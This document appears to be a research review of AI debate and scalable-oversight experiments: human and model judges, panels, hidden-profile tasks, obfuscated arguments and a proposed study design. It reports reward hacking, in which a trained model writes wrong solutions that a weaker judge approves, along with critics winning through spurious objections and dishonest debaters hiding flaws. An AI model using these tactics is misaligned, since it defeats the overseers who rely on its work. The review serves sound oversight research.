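The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to read each story and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using up to three quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers always had the story, sometimes with the quotations and sometimes with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Three people judged each question separately, and the result was the same whether the researchers looked at majority or unanimous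 verdicts.

The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, which might be why their arguments didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their results in a pilot, worked alone with up to five minutes for each judgement, and could abstain. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the payments rewarded abstaining more strongly, the judges were right 66.7 per cent of the time without arguments and 64.7 per cent with them.

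Later experiments hid the story from the judge. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debates between humans than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models, also with the text hidden, helped both human and AI judges, and helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, more capable advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, including when they were wrong.

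Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates about mathematics, code and logic, where no text was hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from what the judge could see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the benefit of debate shrinks when the passage is visible, which suggests that debaters were helping judges find evidence as well as check reasoning. Parrish's judges could search the story and already had the best quotations. The baselines also differed, since Parrish's team compared debate with no arguments at all, while Michael's compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time, which is easier to beat.

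### Judges who start with a belief

A judge may also have an opinion about the answer before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. From 650 people, they chose 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge worked alone, decided whether a claim was true or false, and decided again after three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In debates, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side the researchers assigned at random. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

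| Correct judgements | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who accepted the consensus | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptics | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points overall. Among sceptics alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Debate's overall advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. The published figures imply that judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right, and 37 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If the adviser had been right three times in four, and judges had trusted it just as much, they would have been right about 72 per cent of the time (0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37). That is slightly better than after debate, even though these judges would have been no better at spotting a false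 claim. To avoid this problem, some researchers use *open* consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. A judge might first say whether scientists have achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth, then choose between two more specific statements, that a European reactor had produced a record amount of fusion energy or that it had failed to sustain any reaction. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Nobody had to say where the losing argument went wrong.

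| Judge's general belief at the start | Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| False | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| All | 92 | 41% | 58% |

The debates moved nineteen judges from the wrong answer to the right one and four the other way. But the judges had started below chance, and the 58 per cent who ended up right is not clearly better than chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 to 67 per cent). With a single adviser, as described earlier, 49 per cent ended up right. Each condition had only 80 to 92 people, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected mistaken beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so better than a single adviser. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no specialists checked the finished pairs.

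Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. This design tests whether judges learned about the subject or only remembered which side had won. Accuracy was 51 per cent before the debate and 58 per cent after it, again not clearly above chance.

### Judges who know what the AI answered

Reviewers usually know the system's answer, and they may also know that it is normally right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments, which an extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes in full. In both, judges worked alone and chose between two answers after learning that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

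In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. GPT-3.5 itself got exactly three of the four right. Participants guessed, talked to the model for several minutes, and answered again. Half had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

Accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent after the conversation, but always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75 per cent. People who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference that was not significant. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

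In 72 cases, a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Looking for contradictions worked with GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date, but would be much less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

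In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right three quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using a chatbot. Half of them received a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research. For a question about a Lojban translation, one item on the list was simply what a particular word meant. Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would help a non-expert, so the experiment was a weak test of research guidance in general.

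Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Confirming any part of the answer may have made participants more confident in its conclusion. For example, a wrong answer about a contract might quote a real case correctly but misapply it, and a reader who finds that the case and quotation are accurate may stop checking. People in hidden-profile experiments similarly stick to a mistaken first choice, but here the first choice came from the AI.

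Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they too were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. The researchers had recruited this group separately, so it may have differed from the others in ability or effort. Still, seeing answers from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time seems to have helped the average participant very little.

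### Weaker AI models as judges

An experimenter who uses an AI model as the judge can run thousands of cases and choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems, which a computer can mark by running tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only the proposer's defence.

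The researchers chose a measure that gives little credit to a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they calculated

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and *R* is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. They then averaged the two results. If 74 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is 74 per cent accurate. But its *F*₁ is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which averages only 0.43.

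Adding a critic raised this average by 0.14 to 0.16 for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no improvement beyond the first critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with the earlier research on AI critics and inserted bugs, in which a single critique was also useful.

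The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues gained less from debate than people did, perhaps because most already knew the facts. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 72 per cent without reading any arguments and 48 per cent after reading two fluent ones.

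Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, avoided assigning any model a false position. They gave pairs of strong models difficult science and general academic questions, and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. In ordinary debates, each model had to defend its first answer. In "disagreement resolution", the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and could change their minds. A weaker model working alone then gave the final answer.

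| Method | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 20% |
| Debate | 49% |
| Two separate advisers who do not interact | 57% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer, with no judge | 65% |

Disagreement resolution did much better than debate, but the judge contributed little to the result. The two advisers reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experiment therefore shows how well two cooperative models settle their differences, but gives little evidence about whether the judge could have caught a mistake they shared. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the advisers were honest, and say that dishonest models could defeat either method.

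Flawed solutions can also come from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its solution. Over time, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that this judge would accept, which researchers call reward hacking. In another version, the model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer.

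The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model for truly correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and third figures. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words because, without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and others produced a critic that won with spurious objections.

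This design reduces the risk that an experimenter will plant the wrong kind of flaw, because the training produces the flaws that the judge tends to miss. But these flaws are tailored to the weaknesses of one AI model, and people may find them easy to spot.

### Panels of judges

Very few experiments on AI debate have let judges talk to one another. Carro and colleagues write that existing experiments used a single judge for each case. Their experiment is the only one described here in which panels of judges deliberated.

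Their human panels had two to four members, who discussed the case by text chat with a coordinator. Discussion left accuracy unchanged at about 62 per cent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In a second version, one person discussed the debate with two AI models, each of which defended one of the statements. Participants were not told whether they were talking to people or machines. Their accuracy was 54 per cent before the discussion and 57 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance. Each version had little more than a hundred participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

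The researchers also formed 72 nominal groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it, or 65 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. The figures after the debate are higher than those for discussion, but most of the rise came from reading the debate. Across the three conditions that supplied these judges, about 59 per cent of individuals were right after reading. Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority of three such people, judging independently, would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Voting therefore added about four points, which is as much as could be expected from judges only slightly better than chance.

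Voting also did not reliably produce the right answer when most members of a panel had started with a false general belief. After the debate, 42 per cent of these panels voted for it, compared with 83 per cent of panels in which most members had started with a true belief.

Carro and colleagues ran many more panels of AI judges and instructed the judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of three that did not need to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. Minority judges changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

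Panels of seven that mixed different models did better, improving from 58 to 64 per cent during discussion. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic descriptions, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement. They told all the AI judges to hold a particular belief while remaining open to persuasion, and some of the judges' apparent stubbornness or conformity may reflect how they interpreted that instruction.

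## Which tasks suit the study of a judge who must catch a subtle flaw

A panel may approve a flawed piece of AI work because nobody mentioned the fact that exposes the flaw, or because everyone heard that fact and thought it unimportant. These two failures need different remedies, and most of the tasks described so far test for only one of them. The right task therefore depends on which failure the experimenter thinks judges are prone to.

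### Four steps from flaw to rejection

Suppose an AI system's report recommends reopening a bridge because it passed a load test. The test took place in March, and the bridge cracked in May. To reject the report, a judge on the panel has to get through four steps:

1. The decisive fact comes out. The report gives the two dates, or somebody mentions them.
2. The judge attends to the dates and doesn't skim past or forget them.
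3. The judge sees that they are decisive, because a test in March says nothing about cracks that appeared in May.
4. The judge acts on this, although the report seemed convincing and two colleagues have already approved it.

This division into steps is a way of analysing the problem, not an experimental finding. In practice the steps overlap, because someone who already doubts the report will read the dates more carefully.

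The chance of catching the flaw is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the earlier steps. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the judge catches the flaw 25 per cent of the time. A rule that brought out every decisive fact would raise the first figure to 1, but the overall chance only to 28 per cent. Raising the third figure to 0.7 instead would give 35 per cent. An experimenter whose task tests only the first step would overrate the rule and miss the larger gain from improving the third step.

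| Task | Fact comes out | Judge attends to it | Judge sees that it is decisive | Judge acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Murder mystery | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Logic problem | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document with a planted flaw | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Debate about a hidden text | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. A hidden profile about job candidates tests the third step only partly, because a single merit rarely settles the choice. A logic problem gives everyone all the facts in a few sentences, so the difficulty lies in drawing the inference and persuading the others. Reviewers of a document with a planted flaw usually have no earlier opinion to overcome, but the experimenter can give them one by saying that the author is normally right.

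### What hidden profiles share with oversight

The facts that expose a fault in AI work may well be scattered among reviewers. For example, one reviewer of a program might know what the customer asked for and another how the database stores dates, so that neither can see the fault alone. First impressions can also mislead, because training on human approval favours work that looks right. A hidden profile reproduces both the scattered facts and the misleading first impression, in a task whose answer the experimenter knows.

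Hidden profiles also let the experimenter create a mistaken belief and decide at random who has it. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) began with no strong opinion, so the results don't show whether debate works against an existing view or confirmation bias. Later studies used people who already held a view, but people who are sceptical about COVID-19 research, for example, may differ from other judges in many ways, such as how far they trust an AI system. With a hidden profile, any difference between people with misleading sheets and people with neutral ones comes from the sheets. However, these beliefs are only a few minutes old and nobody has a stake in them, so people may give them up more easily than a conviction about vaccines.

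There are also strong reasons to doubt that results will transfer to debates. Members of these groups normally want the same outcome, the facts on their sheets are true, and pooling those facts is usually enough to solve the task, as it was for the AI agents that had to disclose everything. In a debate, at least one advocate wants the wrong answer to win, so the judge still has to decide whom to believe after both sides have said everything they know.

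### Groups whose members compete

The psychologists Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero raised the first of these objections in 2004, when they criticised research on hidden profiles for assuming that group members cooperate and exchange information objectively. The alternative view, called motivated information sharing, is that people choose what to reveal according to their goals.

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, tested this with groups of three French students who investigated a road accident. Everyone had the same 19 facts about the accident and the four people who might have caused it. Each member also had three clues that the others lacked. Together these pointed to a wrong suspect, but one of them cleared another member's wrong suspect. For example, one member's clues pointed to Mr X, who was 53 and had been drinking, but another member knew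 that the guilty person was under 30. Only Mr X's 17-year-old son fitted all nine clues. Members kept their fact sheets during the discussion, and the sheets showed which facts were unshared.

The researchers told cooperating groups to find the best solution together, and told members of competing groups to outperform the others by being the first to offer it. Participants in both kinds of group earned nothing for being right.

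| | Cooperating, first experiment | Competing, first experiment | Cooperating, second experiment | Competing, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| All members right | 93% | 33% | 85% | 22% |
| At least one member right | 93% | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Unshared facts as a share of facts mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Statements that ruled out a member's first choice | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

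The procedure exaggerates the difference between competing and cooperating groups in how often all members were right. When a competing member was ready to answer, they wrote the answer down secretly and the discussion ended, so the others could not learn from it. In the first experiment, competing groups talked for 131 seconds on average. Cooperating groups had also reached their answer by about then, but they kept talking, for 216 seconds on average, which gave doubtful members time to catch up. The row for at least one correct member is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a large difference.

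Toma and Butera conclude that competing groups failed mainly because they did not use facts to rule out their first choices, and less because they withheld facts. Their statistical analysis supports this only weakly, because the two measures overlap and about 30 groups are too few to separate them. Somebody who says "It can't be Mrs Y, because the guilty person is a man", for example, both reveals a clue and rules out a suspect. In the second experiment, members who competed also trusted one another less, and this mistrust statistically accounted for both the withholding of facts and the failure to rule out first choices. But it was measured after the discussion, so the mistrust may have been a result of the others' secrecy as well as a cause of it.

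A participant who doesn't mention a clue may not have realised that it mattered. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, removed this ambiguity by showing participants only labels, such as "important, private", with no content to misjudge. Each participant received 12 items, six private and six public, half of them marked as important (described in Bălău and Utz, 2017, *Information sharing as strategic behaviour*). In three experiments, people motivated to help the group revealed their important private items. Selfish people concealed these items or lied about them, and shared public and unimportant ones to appear cooperative. An experimenter who only counted the items each person mentioned could therefore mistake a deceptive advocate for a helpful one.

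Bălău and Utz used real facts in a mystery about the theft of the *Mona Lisa*. Participants shared more of their private facts when the software delivered the facts directly than when participants had to fetch them from folders, especially if they were motivated to help the group. So an experimenter who wants to study motives should deliver facts to both advocates in the same way.

The situation in *Social motives and strategic misrepresentation in social decision making* (2004) is closer to a debate, because participants gave information to a separate decision maker. In the first of its four experiments, they gave less accurate and more false information to a competitive decision maker than to a cooperative one. But the decision affected the decision maker's own payoff, whereas the judge of a debate is supposed to be neutral.

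These experiments show that people with selfish goals hide decisive facts, but not that opposed advocates would leave a judge worse informed. In a debate, the advocate for the right answer gains by revealing the decisive fact. The groups in the accident experiments had no such advocate, and their members had to judge the case as well as compete.

### Whether truth wins before a weaker judge

Supporters of debate hope for something like "truth wins", where the judge ends up with the right answer if one debater has it. Of the four conditions for demonstrating an answer, the debater's motivation is the easiest to meet, because the debater is trying to win. The judge must also share the debaters' standard of proof, have enough information to check the argument, and be able to recognise a correct argument. A judge who knows far less than the debaters may not recognise one, like the 13-year-olds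 who discussed a physics problem without having learned the concept it depended on.

In addition, the experiments that support "truth wins" had no skilled opponent arguing for the wrong answer. Suppose a judge finds the argument for the right answer sound with probability *t*, and the argument for the wrong answer sound with probability *f*. If only one argument seems sound, the judge chooses that side, and otherwise tosses a coin. The judge is then right with probability

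½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

"Truth wins" requires *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. A judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 is right 90 per cent of the time. If better debaters raised *t* to 0.95 and *f* to 0.75, the judge would be right only 60 per cent of the time, even though the honest argument would be more convincing. Better debaters therefore make the judge more accurate only if they raise *t* by more than they raise *f*.

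In the experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters did help judges. A safeguard may explain this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that judges in the early debates about hidden texts saw short, verified quotations, and a debater who cannot invent evidence has fewer ways to make a wrong answer seem sound. The result may not hold in tasks where the judge cannot check the quotations. To estimate *t* and *f*, an experimenter can show each argument alone to separate judges and ask them whether it is sound.

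### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The honest debater may not be able to find the flaw either. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning leads to a false conclusion, and both debaters may know that it contains an error without knowing where, so the honest debater can do little better than guess which step to challenge.

A computer can quickly prove that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can support this by claiming that it has no prime factors below some value and none above that value. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without learning something about where the factors lie, and finding them is far harder than proving that they exist.

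If one step of a 100-step argument is false, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose half of all 100-step arguments are sound and the other half have one false step. If the judge checks five steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. An honest debater can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

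*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate to protect the judge from obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first debater must then find a flaw in these estimates, and loses if neither side can find one. The method works only for arguments that do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

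*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same restriction. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption that the judge will accept if most of the 99 relevant papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random, and a 96 per cent chance by checking ten. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and ten checks would find a single error only 20 per cent of the time. Under the paper's new rules, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

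Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims, Alice breaks it down in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one debate in 64 on average. About 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, even though splitting each claim into 99 at every level produces almost a million claims at the bottom. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no other set of rules can do substantially better if it treats human judgement only as a source of answers, so further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

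The method saves no work on a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, because one false step ruins the proof and Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 100 chance of finding that step. Many proofs and programs with a planted flaw are like this. An experimenter should therefore include some arguments in which every step matters and others that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

The mathematics also assumes that whatever the human judge says is correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) relaxes this assumption by letting people be wrong about a small share of questions, at most *ε*, without anyone knowing which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overrule the human's answers on up to that share of questions, so a claim survives only if its argument still works when some of those answers are wrong.

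Irving points out that this share depends on which questions people receive. Somebody who is wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions might be wrong about most of the questions that skilled debaters steer towards. In a comment, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many questions have no known answer. Irving suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Tasks with a known answer offer another partial check, because the experimenter can compare judges' errors on randomly chosen questions with their errors on questions that debaters chose in order to win.

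### Converting a hidden profile into a test of oversight

To test whether results from hidden profiles apply to oversight, an experimenter can change the task one feature at a time. Suppose a hospital must buy one of two infusion pumps, North or South. The rule is to buy the cheaper pump unless its alarm fails more than twice per 1,000 hours of use. The three judges know that South is cheaper, has the longer warranty and is the nurses' favourite. Two advocates have the results of a trial on 40 wards, in which North's alarm failed 5 times in 5,000 hours of use and South's failed 12 times in 4,000. South's alarm therefore failed 3 times per 1,000 hours, so the hospital should buy North.

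In the sound version, South's advocate writes that the alarm failed 12 times in 4,000 hours, or 3 times per 1,000 hours, and that staff noticed every failure. In the flawed version, the advocate reports 12 failures in 8,000 hours, or 1.5 per 1,000. The ward logs that come with both versions show that the pumps were switched off for half of those hours. The two arguments differ only in their figures, and a panel that misses the error will choose the wrong pump.

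Each panel judges eight different cases of this kind, two in each condition, in random order and with a fixed time limit:

| Condition | Advocates earn a bonus if | Planted flaw | What North's advocate knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooperation | The panel chooses correctly | No | All the results |
| 2. Competition | The panel chooses their pump | No | All the results |
| 3. Flaw the opponent can locate | The panel chooses their pump | Yes | Where the error is |
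| 4. Flaw the opponent cannot locate | The panel chooses their pump | Yes | Only that South breaks the rule |

Condition 1 is close to an ordinary hidden profile, and each later condition changes one thing. The ward logs have to be long, or North's advocate would find the error in condition 4 anyway. A few extra cases, scored separately, should have a harmless error in the argument for the right pump, such as an exaggerated saving on repairs. Otherwise the judges would learn that whichever side makes an error is arguing for the wrong pump.

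Half of the panels talk freely. The other half must list the facts from both sides before anyone names a preference, because a similar rule has helped groups with some hidden profiles. The experiment also needs two comparison groups: individual judges who receive the complete trial results without advocates, and nominal panels whose members read the same arguments and vote without talking.

The experimenter records which pump each panel chooses, and whether and where it reports an error. The reports give *d*′, the measure of how well panels tell flawed arguments from sound ones. Other records show at which step a panel failed:

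- The transcript shows whether the decisive fact came out.
- A short recall test shows whether the judges attended to it.
- The follow-up test described for planted flaws, here with the relevant log entries, shows whether judges can see that the fact is decisive.
- Judges' private choices just before the vote show whether anyone saw the problem but gave way to the majority.

Suppose listing the facts first raises the share of correct choices by 20 percentage points in condition 1. The results would count against transfer if the gain in conditions 3 and 4 were close to zero and significantly smaller than in condition 1, and *d*′ had not improved. If the gain had already disappeared in condition 2, the likely cause would be competition between the advocates. If it disappeared only in condition 3, the likely cause would be the false claim. If it remained in condition 3 but not in condition 4,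 the rule would depend on an opponent who can point to the error.

A failure in conditions 3 and 4 would mean little if the judges could not have recognised the error. In a pilot, at least 80 per cent of a separate group of judges should therefore recognise it when they see the relevant entries. If listing the facts first did not help in condition 1, there would be no benefit that could transfer.

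About 52 panels under each rule would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the gain from 20 points to zero. That is 312 judges, not counting the comparison groups. Detecting a fall from 20 points to 10 would take about four times as many. Both estimates assume that panels choose correctly about half the time and that their results on any two cases have a correlation of 0.3. The experimenter should also draw each panel's eight cases from a larger and more varied pool.

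### Matching the task to the research question

| Research question | Suitable task | Most important comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers tell one another what they know? | Hidden profile | Groups in which everyone has all the facts |
| Can a group build a proof from scattered evidence? | Murder mystery with clues that clear suspects | Individuals with all the clues |
| Can one judge who is right persuade two who are wrong? | Logic problem | Groups that start with exactly one correct member |
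| Do reviewers notice errors in work that looks sound? | Documents with and without planted flaws | The same number of people working separately |
| Does an opponent help a judge who cannot see the evidence? | Debate about a hidden text | One adviser who argues for the answer it believes |
| Can a debate correct a false first impression? | Hidden profile presented by two advocates | Judges who receive neutral facts first |
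| Can judges cope with an error that neither side can locate? | Long argument with a planted flaw | An equally long, sound argument |
| Does a discussion rule still work with dishonest advocates? | The converted hidden profile | The same rule with cooperative advocates |

Researchers who want to train AI debaters as well as test judges also need a task that is neither too simple nor too complex. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that ordinary training on human ratings may already work well on a simple task, while training on a task that is too complex for current systems may never get started. As AI systems improve, tasks that are too simple become the more likely problem.

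Documents with planted flaws are usually the best choice for an experimenter who can run only one task, because they test whether judges notice a decisive detail and understand it, which judges cannot do just by pooling facts. With little extra work, the experimenter could also tell the judges beforehand that the author is nearly always right and collect a private verdict from each before they meet, which would show whether they act on what they find.
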